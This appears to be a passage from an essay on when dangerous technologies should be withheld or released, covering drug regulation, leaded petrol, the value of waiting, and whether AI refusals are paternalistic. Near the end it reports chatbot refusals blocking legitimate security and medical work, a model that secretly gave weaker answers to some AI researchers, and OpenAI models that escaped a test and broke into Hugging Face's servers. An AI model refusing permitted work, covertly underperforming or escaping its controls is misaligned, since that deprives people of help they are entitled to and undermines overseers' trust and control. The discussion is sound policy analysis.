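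But nobody had predicted the birth defects either, so ignorance about the future is not enough to justify release. The surprises also have to be good on balance. Wildavsky thought history showed that they were, because societies had become safer while constantly introducing new hazards. The sociologist James Short (1990) disagrees, arguing in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that some of the improvement came from governments monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation. In a review of Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, Katzman accepts that rich societies are safer on average but doubts that every increase in wealth helps. Utah, for example, was poorer than Nevada, but its people lived much longer. The historical record also consists of accidents that societies survived, so it is weak evidence about technologies that could cause something worse.

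### What people learn only from use

The premise about finding harms is stronger, because some dangers are too rare for any practical test to reveal. The antibiotic chloramphenicol causes a fatal reaction in one patient out of every 25,000 to 50,000. Suppose that the true figure is one in 30,000 and that a company tests the drug on 3,000 people. The chance that the trial includes even one death is

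1 − (1 − 1/30,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10, or 10%.

Among a million patients, about 33 would die, and doctors might notice the pattern. More testing would not necessarily have caught thalidomide either. When scientists later gave it to animals, 13 of 22 experiments failed to show the effect.

The FDA was still considering thalidomide when reports of birth defects arrived from Europe. Gieringer thinks the agency might well have approved the drug without them. On this view, Americans escaped the harm partly because other countries had already approved it. A cautious country can learn from permissive ones in this way only if the harm stays in the countries that use the technology.

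Trial and error makes people safer only when they can survive, notice and correct the errors. Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" holds that a whole society stays safe because its parts take risks and some of those parts fail. This works if the failures are independent. Short points out that in tightly connected systems one failure can set off others, and that damage to the natural world may pass a point beyond which it cannot recover.

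Harm may also stay hidden for a long time. DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women, caused cancer in some of their daughters, but this did not become apparent for nearly a generation. People also do not always act on the harm they see. Doctors linked a concentrated asthma inhaler to deaths as early as 1964, but the first public warnings came three years later. About 3,500 children died from overdoses between 1962 and 1970.

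Wildavsky did not recommend relying on resilience alone. In his 1979 letter, he conceded that doing so would overload a society's ability to respond, and said that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry. According to Short, he preferred anticipation in his later book when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it.

### Deaths from delay

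Drug approval is the standard example of benefits lost to precaution. Since 1962, American law has required companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe before they sell it. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's estimate that this requirement cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. Other causes may have contributed, because the decline began some months before the law took effect and foreign countries had a similar decline.

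Gieringer estimated how many lives were lost to delays in drug approval. He calculated that between 1950 and 1977 new drugs reduced annual deaths by 50 to 102 per 100,000 Americans, or about 2 to 4 for each year of progress. Delaying every drug by a year would have raised the annual death rate by about that much, causing 37,000 to 76,000 more deaths per decade. Approval of important drugs was taking 8 to 19 months, so he estimated that delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. By his estimate, American strictness, compared with the looser rules abroad, prevented only 5,000 to 10,000 deaths and serious injuries per decade.

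In November 1981 the FDA approved the beta blocker timolol for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after a study had shown that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. At that rate, the drug might have saved about 4,000 to 5,800 people during those seven months.

Gieringer acknowledges that these figures are rough. He assumed that a delay in approval postpones all later benefits equally, but doctors rarely used some blood-pressure drugs for over a decade after approval. American doctors could also have prescribed an older beta blocker to heart patients instead of waiting for timolol, although few liked to use a drug for an unapproved purpose. Because he compared the United States with countries that also regulated drugs, he did not measure what would happen if companies could sell any drug.

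A later study, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005), makes a better comparison. From 1992, drug companies paid fees to the FDA, which in return had to meet targets for reviewing applications. The study estimates that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000. This is good evidence that slow approval kills people, but it doesn't support release by default, because companies still had to prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it. Much of the harm from precaution evidently came from slow reviews, which the government could speed up without shifting the burden of proof.

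### Deaths from permission

Companies began adding lead to petrol in 1922 because it made engines run more smoothly. Two years later, dozens of workers at an American refinery went to hospital with lead poisoning and five died, according to Arab News' *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*. Even so, almost all the world's petrol contained lead until the 1970s. American filling stations had to offer unleaded petrol from 1974, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped in 2021.

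The United Nations Environment Programme, which campaigned for the ban, estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year, according to DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021). This estimate is global, so it is not directly comparable with Gieringer's American estimates. Blood measurements support the claim that the ban greatly reduced people's exposure. The systematic review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* found that average blood lead levels fell in every country with suitable studies as the lead content of petrol fell.

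Trial and error worked badly for leaded petrol. The refinery deaths were obvious, but the slower harm to the public was hard to see because exhaust fumes reached almost everyone, leaving few unexposed people for comparison. No doctor could say that petrol had caused a particular patient's illness. These victims were as hard to identify as the patients who die waiting for a drug, so that difficulty is not a reason to favour permission. Correction was also slow and remains incomplete. *A Temporal Association between Accumulated Petrol (Gasoline) Lead Emissions*, an Australian study, reports an expected half-life of about 700 years for lead in city soils.

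The workers who died in 1924 had handled concentrated lead. A supporter of the permissive approach could argue that their deaths were strong evidence of harm and that governments should have acted on them. But the companies could say that nobody had shown any danger from the small amounts in exhaust, and under a permissive rule that was enough for them to keep selling.

### Which mistakes regulators make

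Newspapers reported thalidomide widely and paid little attention to the people whom an unavailable drug might have saved. An official who approves a dangerous drug can expect angry victims and perhaps a hearing in Congress, while one who delays a good drug usually faces neither. Thierer adds that established companies exploit fears about new products to protect their own.

But this pressure can change. After critics publicised the delays, Congress held hearings in 1979 and the FDA created a faster route for important drugs. Approval times for those drugs fell by as much as 40%. The pressure also differs between governments. A powerful industry backed leaded petrol, and officials erred toward permission for half a century. The premise therefore applies best to agencies that must approve each product before sale. It is a good reason to make those agencies answer for delays, but it gives little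 reason to assume that governments in general restrict too much.

### When paying afterwards is not enough

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, even if it doesn't need permission to release a product. More prefers this arrangement, in which courts hold people liable in proportion to the risk they could have foreseen. Wildavsky also admired the older law of negligence, but he thought modern courts had discouraged useful products by making companies pay even when they were not at fault.

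In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) sets out the limits of liability using four considerations: whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what liability and regulation each cost to run.

Suppose a company owns $100 million and has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $1 billion of damage. It could prevent the accident for $5 million. The expected damage is $10 million (1% of $1 billion), so prevention is worth the money to society. But the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $1 million (1% of $100 million), and it saves money by taking the risk. If the victims also have only an even chance of tracing the harm to the company, its expected loss falls to $500,000. Leaded petrol is an extreme case of the tracing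 problem, because exhaust from many companies' fuel mixed in the same air.

Regulation has a different weakness, since regulators often know less about a risk than the company does. Shavell (1983) concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk appropriately by itself.

Bans on particular products also have limits, because they are much less effective against something that people can already copy for themselves. The arthritis drug Oraflex killed more than 70 people in Britain and the United States before it was withdrawn in 1982. The withdrawal prevented further deaths because patients depended on a continuing supply.

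### How far apart are the moderate versions?

Thierer denies that his position is absolute and accepts that governments should restrict uranium and bazookas. Similarly, More would consider proportionate restrictions when a harm is both significantly probable and severe. The European Commission's version of the precautionary principle also requires proportionate measures and attention to their costs, so moderates on both sides agree about a good deal.

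| | Moderate precaution | Moderate permission |
|---|---|---|
| What happens while the evidence is incomplete? | Proportionate precautions | Release |
| Who must supply evidence? | The developer, once critics describe a plausible harm | Those who want a restriction |
| How strong must the evidence of harm be? | Plausible | Strong enough to show a significant probability |
| Do the costs of restriction count? | Yes | Yes |
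| Does irreversible harm call for more care? | Yes | Yes |

The remaining differences can still decide a case. Thierer says that precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. If a harm has to meet all five conditions, leaded petrol's slow poisoning of the public would not have qualified in the 1920s, because it was not immediate and nobody had shown that it was probable. Thierer also wants a rigorous cost-benefit analysis before any restriction. If nobody can estimate the probabilities, this requirement favours release however great the danger.

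Shavell's point about knowledge suggests that the law can reasonably require developers to supply test results even where it permits release by default, because they usually know their own products best. Gieringer's proposal for medicines went partly in this direction. He would have let patients buy unapproved drugs, but with prominent warnings, graded safety ratings and better monitoring of side effects. He conceded that antibiotics might need stricter control, because resistance endangers people who never took the drug.

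## When is it worth waiting before a release that cannot be undone?

Moderate supporters of precaution and of permission agree that irreversible harm calls for more care. How long a developer should wait before an irreversible release depends on what people could learn or prepare in the meantime, and on whether waiting would actually prevent the danger.

### Keeping a choice open

Economists worked out a value for waiting in the 1970s, when they were studying the development of wild land. Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam now or wait. If it waits, it can still build the dam next year, but it cannot restore a flooded valley. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a simple comparison of average benefits undervalues preservation if people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, because only preservation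 lets the government act on what it learns. This holds even if the government is not averse to risk. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

Economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if they are uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and they can learn something by waiting.

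### A worked example

Suppose a developer could publish a new system today. There is a 0.9 probability that the system is safe and would bring benefits worth 10, and a 0.1 probability that it is dangerous and would do damage of 50. The units could be years of life, or anything else in which people can compare the two, and the numbers are only illustrative. Releasing now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

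An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve this release, since 4 is better than nothing. But suppose the developer could first spend some months on a test that shows for certain whether the system is dangerous. The delay would reduce the benefit of a safe system from 10 to 9, and a dangerous system would stay in the laboratory. Waiting is worth

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1.

On average, the delay reduces the benefits by 0.9 and avoids 5 in damage. The whole gain comes from the test, because if the developer waited just as long, learned nothing and then released the system, the result would be 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 50 = 3.1, which is worse than releasing at once.

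Irreversibility matters just as much. Suppose the developer could withdraw a dangerous system after it had done damage of only 5. Releasing now would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, and the test would not be worth the delay. So a company could have good reason to offer a model through its own service while holding back the weights for more testing.

For a new medicine, the 10 would represent the lives it saves, and the drop from 10 to 9 would represent the patients who die during the review. The 50 would be the harm from side effects, and the 0.1 would be experts' estimate of how likely that harm is. For an unfamiliar technology, this probability is usually the hardest number to defend, because there are few similar cases to count.

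The value of 0 for withholding also needs a defence, because it assumes the world is tolerable without the technology. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Considering only people now alive, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, although many of his models favour a short pause before full deployment. He warns that the paper leaves out other important factors. For example, he does not work out the best timing for someone whose main aim is to minimise the risk to humanity's whole future.

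### Collingridge's dilemma

A conclusive test may not exist. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. Once the effects are clear, industries and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol is a good example, since governments could have stopped it cheaply only before its harm to the public was clear.

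Waiting can be worthwhile even if the test is imperfect. If the test missed half of all dangerous systems, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.05 × 50 = 5.6. If it also wrongly failed one safe system in five, that value would fall to 3.98, slightly less than the value of releasing now. A developer who asks for more time should therefore be able to say what the tests would detect and how often they would be wrong.

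Collingridge's own answer was to learn from use while keeping mistakes small. He wanted people to introduce technologies in small steps, keep them flexible, and avoid any that did not allow this. This resembles Wildavsky's trial and error, but it gives a reason to reject some technologies from the start.

Recent work on business decisions reaches a similar compromise. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can adopt an AI system fully, try it on a small scale, or wait. The company may have more reason to put off full adoption if it expects much better systems soon, but adopting now can be worth more than waiting if it would learn a great deal from full use. The model concerns a company's own profits, so it has little bearing on danger to the public. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) models AI companies as making frequent reversible changes and rarer ones that are hard to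 reverse.

A small trial is a good way out of Collingridge's dilemma only if it stays small. A developer can keep a trial small while the model runs only on its own service, but not once even a hundred customers have the weights.

### Rivals and defenders

So far the example has assumed that waiting prevents the damage. Now suppose that a rival will release a comparable system anyway, and that the two systems are either both safe or both dangerous. Waiting still reduces the benefit but no longer prevents the damage, so it is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 50 = 3.1. Releasing now is still worth 4, provided that a second dangerous system would do no further damage.

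The delay might also give defenders time to repair software, stock medicines or train staff. If these steps cut the damage from 50 to 30, waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 30 = 5.1.

| Situation | Release now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 4 | 8.1 | Wait |
| A rival will release an equally dangerous system | 4 | 3.1 | Release now |
| The same rival, but defenders use the delay to cut the damage to 30 | 4 | 5.1 | Wait |

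Small changes in these assumptions do not always change the decision. Without help from defenders, releasing now is better only if the rival is more than 82% likely to release a dangerous system. If the rival is certain to release one, waiting is better only if defenders reduce the damage to below 41.

A developer's prediction that its rival will release can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two developers hold equally dangerous systems and both want the best result for society. If both wait for the test, the result is 8.1. But if each expects the other to release, each does better by releasing, and the result is 4. "Somebody else will do it anyway" is then accurate, but only because both believe it, and a verifiable agreement to wait would leave everyone better off. Companies may also have selfish reasons for either choice. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a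 company earning subscriptions from a closed model may withhold too much, while one that gains customers by publishing weights may release too much.

Commey's main argument is that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar ability. A government or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the weights or build a substitute, while a small hospital's engineers cannot. A restriction can then delay the defenders longer than the attackers. One remedy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. This gives them a real head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If each side has a constant chance per month of finishing, the probability of success is

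μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the defenders' rate per year, λ is the attackers' rate, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and even an unlimited one would not do noticeably better. If defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, it succeeds about 70% of the time.

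For language models, people can observe some of these quantities. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it; for Kimi K3, the gap was 11 days. Commey also cites tests of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. That lag gives a rough idea of how soon a rival might release a model with similar ability. But nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers take to get a substitute, or how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. For language models, the fall from 50 to 30 is therefore the least certain number in the example, and it can determine the result.

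### Ten careful developers

A rival need not be reckless or greedy to release something dangerous. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show how a group of well-meaning people can do it through honest mistakes. Suppose ten developers each have the same harmful system, and each would release it only if it seemed good for the world. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is

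1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65%.

Even if the developers' judgment is excellent on average, the most optimistic one determines whether a release happens. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. A landowner named Thomas Austin did, reportedly thinking that a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

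In the worked example, there would be a 61% chance that at least one of nine rivals with this error rate would release a dangerous system while the developer ran its test. Waiting would be worth about 5.0, still more than releasing now. Releasing now would become the better choice only with 17 or more such rivals.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers can share their evidence, although this is awkward when the evidence is dangerous. They can demand a larger expected benefit before acting, by asking what they would believe if everyone else had decided against release. Or they can defer to the group by following existing laws, holding a majority vote, or estimating how such a vote would go. A developer who loses the vote can still disagree but should not act alone. Voting works well when errors are independent, since the chance that six or more of the ten developers wrongly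 judge the harmful system safe is then about 1 in 6,800.

Real developers often use the same tests and read the same research, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would be 10% instead of 65%, but a vote would not reduce it further.

Deferring to a group does the most damage when its members are biased against release. Suppose a system would be beneficial, but each of ten developers independently has a 60% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. If they act separately, at least one will almost certainly release it. If release needs six votes, the group will block it 83% of the time. Vetoes can also block a good release. If ten officials each have a veto and an independent 10% chance of misjudging the release, they will block it 65% of the time.

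Many people in history were right to defy their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. He would probably have lost a vote on the leak among the officials who could read them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that a vote could include people affected by the decision. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, rejects their remedy and defends unilateral action.

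The case for deferring is strongest when the release is irreversible and the group will reconsider, because a second vote can then correct a mistaken delay but not a mistaken release. Ellsberg's situation was different, because the war was killing people while he waited and the officials around him had little reason to change their minds.

### Black balls and surveillance

Voting does not help against people who want to do harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology gave such people enormous power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

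Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today. Other dangerous technologies might give governments, rather than individuals, a reason to take catastrophic risks. If the builders of the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1% chance that it would set fire to the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to check, Bostrom thinks they might have tested it anyway for fear that Germany would build one first.

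Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from its present condition. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious cooperation problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of over half of world output for more than a decade. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

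In his view, secrecy can only buy time, because other people will rediscover what one group conceals. He wants to use that time to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones. Some dangers may have no technical defence, and for these he considers much more drastic measures, such as a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, computers detect suspicious behaviour, and officers respond. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. To work against the worst dangers, it would need a global authority that could make every country take part.

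The most serious objection is that a tyrant who controlled this system could detect any opposition before it began, and might stay in power permanently. Bostrom accepts that even an unused system would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", and he does not conclude that governments should build one. He suggests that safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve its use, might reduce the risk. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that oppressive surveillance could radicalise people and so increase the number who want to destroy civilisation. He would rather map possible technologies in advance and look for the dangerous ones, although a useful map would require people to predict inventions, which they have often failed to do.

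In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also warns against basing policy on extreme and unlikely cases.

The reasons for delaying an irreversible release also apply to universal surveillance, because its victims might never be able to dismantle it. The argument that small risks of ruin accumulate applies too, since each new government would be another chance for a tyrant to take control. Bostrom's best reply is that the system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might come with only hours or days of warning. That would be a strong reason to build it in advance if there were good evidence that a particular discovery of this kind was close. The mere possibility of one is a much weaker reason, and it must be weighed against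 a danger already familiar from the history of police states. Narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories, protect against fewer threats, but a government can repeal them if they turn out to be mistaken.

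## Is withholding a dangerous technology paternalistic?

People who cannot get a drug, a weapon or an answer from a chatbot often complain of being treated like children. The complaint is accurate if the restriction is meant for their own good. If it is meant to protect others, they may still have a serious grievance, but usually not about paternalism.

### Dworkin's conditions and Mill's bridge

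The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a widely used definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or by failing to do it, if three conditions hold:

- The act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- The person has not consented to it.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will make the person better off, or otherwise promote that person's interests or values.

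Dworkin finds the first condition, interference with liberty, the hardest to pin down. He imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling with instructions to spend it in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so the father does not seem to have interfered with anyone's liberty. A company that decides not to publish its own model is in a similar position, because nobody had a right to the weights. A government that forbids the company to publish them clearly does interfere.

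Customers who accept a closed model's terms of use consent, in some sense, to the restrictions the company tells them about, but not to any it hides.

The classic objection to paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Dworkin's article *Paternalism* starts from Mill's principle, now known as the harm principle, that people may interfere with anyone's liberty of action only for self-protection. Under this principle, harm to others is necessary but not sufficient to justify using force against an adult, so a government cannot justify a ban merely by pointing to some risk to third parties.

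Mill allowed an exception for people who do not know what they are doing. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time for a warning, a passer-by may pull them back. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this kind of view soft paternalism: we may intervene when a choice is not fully voluntary or informed, but must otherwise respect it. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop people who know the bridge is unsafe and want to cross anyway.

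*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) sets out two liberal objections to the practice. The practical objection is that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run. The other is that paternalism violates people's right to autonomy, even when it turns out well for them. Evidence about a particular technology could answer the practical objection but not the one about autonomy.

### Protecting users, bystanders and beliefs

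A chatbot that refuses to tell an adult what dose of a legal drug is dangerous, because the adult might take too much, is plainly paternalistic. A law can be paternalistic even if it restricts someone other than the person it protects. Dworkin's example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers for the sake of smokers who would have accepted the risk. Similarly, a law against publishing a model because its users might become emotionally dependent on it would restrict the developer but be paternalistic towards the users.

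If a chatbot refuses to write software for breaking into a hospital's computers, the refusal is meant to protect the patients. Dworkin's third condition requires that an interference be for the good of the person interfered with, so this refusal is not paternalistic toward the person who asked.

Many restrictions are meant to protect both the people they restrict and third parties. Dworkin asks what to say about a law that a legislature passes for paternalistic reasons but could have justified on other grounds. For decisions about release, it seems most useful to ask whether the danger to third parties would justify the restriction by itself. If not, the restriction's supporters have to defend it as paternalism.

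A developer might also withhold something because the public could draw the wrong conclusions from it. For example, a chatbot might refuse to set out the best arguments for a fringe medical theory. The user remains free to act, so the refusal would not be paternalistic if paternalism meant only restricting liberty of action. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that includes interference with someone's decision-making. Philosophers use the term "epistemic paternalism" for controlling what information people receive, without consulting them, so that they will form more accurate beliefs. A judge does this by keeping a defendant's earlier convictions from a jury that might give them too much weight. That seems reasonable, partly because the rule is public and lawyers for both sides can argue over how to apply it. A company that filters ideas for millions of people seldom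 gives them a similar chance to object.

The question is harder if the fringe theory might lead people to harm others, perhaps by refusing vaccines. In 1972 the philosopher Thomas Scanlon argued that a government may not suppress speech merely because it could persuade people to do harm, but may stop someone from publishing an easy way to make nerve gas at home. The recipe gives a murderer the means to kill, while an argument does harm only if its audience finds it convincing, so anyone who suppresses the argument is overriding the audience's judgment. Scanlon was writing about governments, but his distinction also makes a chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a weapon much easier to defend than a refusal to discuss an opinion.

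Refusals to answer social and political questions are not always meant to protect the reader. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) treats these refusals as embedding moral judgments that developers programmed or models learned. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports on a study showing that major models are likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. Such a refusal protects the leader rather than the reader, so it is better described as censorship than as paternalism.

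### Drugs, guns, chemicals and chatbots

Laws on older dangerous products mix these purposes in different proportions.

| Restriction | Who is mainly protected? | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription for a blood-pressure drug | The patient | Yes |
| Prescription for an antibiotic | The patient, and anyone whom resistant bacteria might infect | Partly |
| Waiting period before buying a gun | The buyer and possible victims | Partly |
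| Licence to buy chemicals used in explosives | Bystanders | No |
| Chatbot's refusal to answer an adult's medical question | The user | Yes, if that is the real reason |
| Chatbot's refusal to answer a security question | Owners of vulnerable computers | No |

A prescription rule is hard paternalism when it stops even a well-informed adult from buying the drug without a doctor's agreement. Gieringer's proposal to let patients buy unapproved drugs that carry warnings is close to what a soft paternalist would want.

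Gun laws are harder to classify. More than half of gun deaths in the United States are suicides, so a waiting period protects buyers as well as the people they might shoot. Protecting the buyer in this way is soft paternalism, because a suicidal impulse often passes and someone who still wants the gun afterwards can have it. Unlike a waiting period, a permanent ban on owning guns also takes a means of self-defence from people who would never have misused it.

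European Union law bars members of the public from buying hydrogen peroxide above a concentration of 12% without a licence, but lets businesses buy it for their work. Few people would call this paternalistic, since the law is meant to prevent bombings rather than to protect buyers from burns. The rule also shows that a restriction meant to protect third parties can still allow legitimate use.

A chatbot asked a medical question could follow Mill's treatment of the bridge by explaining the danger before answering. But it usually can't tell whether the person asking is calm, desperate or 14 years old. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how chatbots answer people in distress, describes a trade-off between paternalism and autonomy. It says that overriding users' requests makes them leave or find a way round the restriction, while complying uncritically abandons a duty of care. It criticises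 current methods for treating this as a choice between safety and autonomy and leaving the intermediate responses largely unspecified. A company may also refuse medical questions because it fears lawsuits, but that refusal is not paternalistic, because the company is protecting itself.

Mill excluded children from his principle, so limits for teenagers need less justification. In November 2026, OpenAI began restricting teenagers' questions about guns even when a question "appears harmless" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). Some critics want more protection for adults as well. In August, OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) took this as an admission that the company knew how to make its product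 less harmful and chose not to do so for adults. A soft paternalist could answer that adults should be able to choose the safer version, but that nobody should impose it on them.

### What innocent users can fairly object to

A restriction that is not paternalistic can still wrong the people it stops, nearly all of whom are usually innocent. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about security flaws, and 100 of them are criminals. A filter that stops 90% of the criminals and 5% of everyone else would stop 90 criminals and about 50,000 innocent people, so about 99.8% of the people it stops would be innocent.

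The filter would still be worth having if each crime it prevented would have done more than about 556 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal, assuming that the criminals could not get the same help elsewhere. An attack that shuts down a hospital easily meets that standard if each mistaken refusal delays someone by a few minutes. A rule for everyone, like a baggage check at an airport, also does not have to express suspicion of anyone in particular.

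The objection is stronger when the developer could tell users apart and doesn't try. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in its commentary *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that companies set their safeguards for the median consumer, so the safeguards suit professionals poorly. Security testers meet refusals even when they have a contract and written permission to attack the system. The firm would prefer different levels of access, with real accountability, and some developers run programmes for vetted users.

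A refusal can also leave people without a means of defence. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines, and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. Mishcon de Reya notes that the intruder was a set of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately reduced their refusals.

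Hugging Face did not agree to bear the burden of those safeguards, and they did not protect it. Even so, it says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. Money is poor compensation for someone defending against a cyberattack. The developer would have to provide quick access to a model that will help, and if it can't, the case for the restriction is weaker.

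### When safety is also good for business

A developer that claims to be protecting third parties may really distrust its users or want to hold back its competitors. This suspicion became a public argument in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that readers of a 319-page safety document found that the model would secretly give weaker answers to people doing certain kinds of advanced AI development. The model's restrictions on biology and hacking, by contrast, sent users to a less powerful model and notified them.

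Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the company "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. Within about a day of the release, the company apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limit visible.

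Andrew Ng, who formerly led the Google Brain research team, accepted the limits on hacking and biological weapons but not the one on AI research. In *Open platforms beat power plays*, Ng (2026) wrote that Anthropic had used "safety" to hinder potential competitors, and that it had stopped hiding its refusal to help AI researchers with its latest abilities but still refused.

The same suspicion extends to what companies ask of governments. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that both companies stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open-weight models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in July with *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), which says that the company has never advocated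 a ban on such models and considers those without dangerous abilities a public good. He wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for smaller developers. Mishcon de Reya agrees with this structure but thinks AI companies should not set the thresholds alone.

A selfish motive does not make a restriction wrong, because a rule can protect both the public and a company's profits. But the motive is a good reason not to take the company's word for the danger. As Howard's objection suggests, it is useful to check whether the company accepts the same limit on its own work. The limit on AI research failed this check. A company could reply that it trusts its own precautions more than other people's, but so could each of its competitors.

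### Domination

None of these critics complained that Anthropic was protecting them from themselves. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) comes closest to stating what they had in common. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, agrees that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. He objects to the hidden limit because Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make", not because it decided badly.

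The political philosopher Philip Pettit calls people dominated when someone else can interfere in their choices without any effective check. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave still depends on the master's goodwill and so is not free.

Paternalism depends on the reason for an interference, while domination depends on the power behind it. A seat-belt law is paternalistic, but voters can repeal it and drivers can challenge a fine in court. A company that could cut off a hospital's AI service at any time and for any reason has power over the hospital, even if it never does so and has no opinion about what is good for the hospital.

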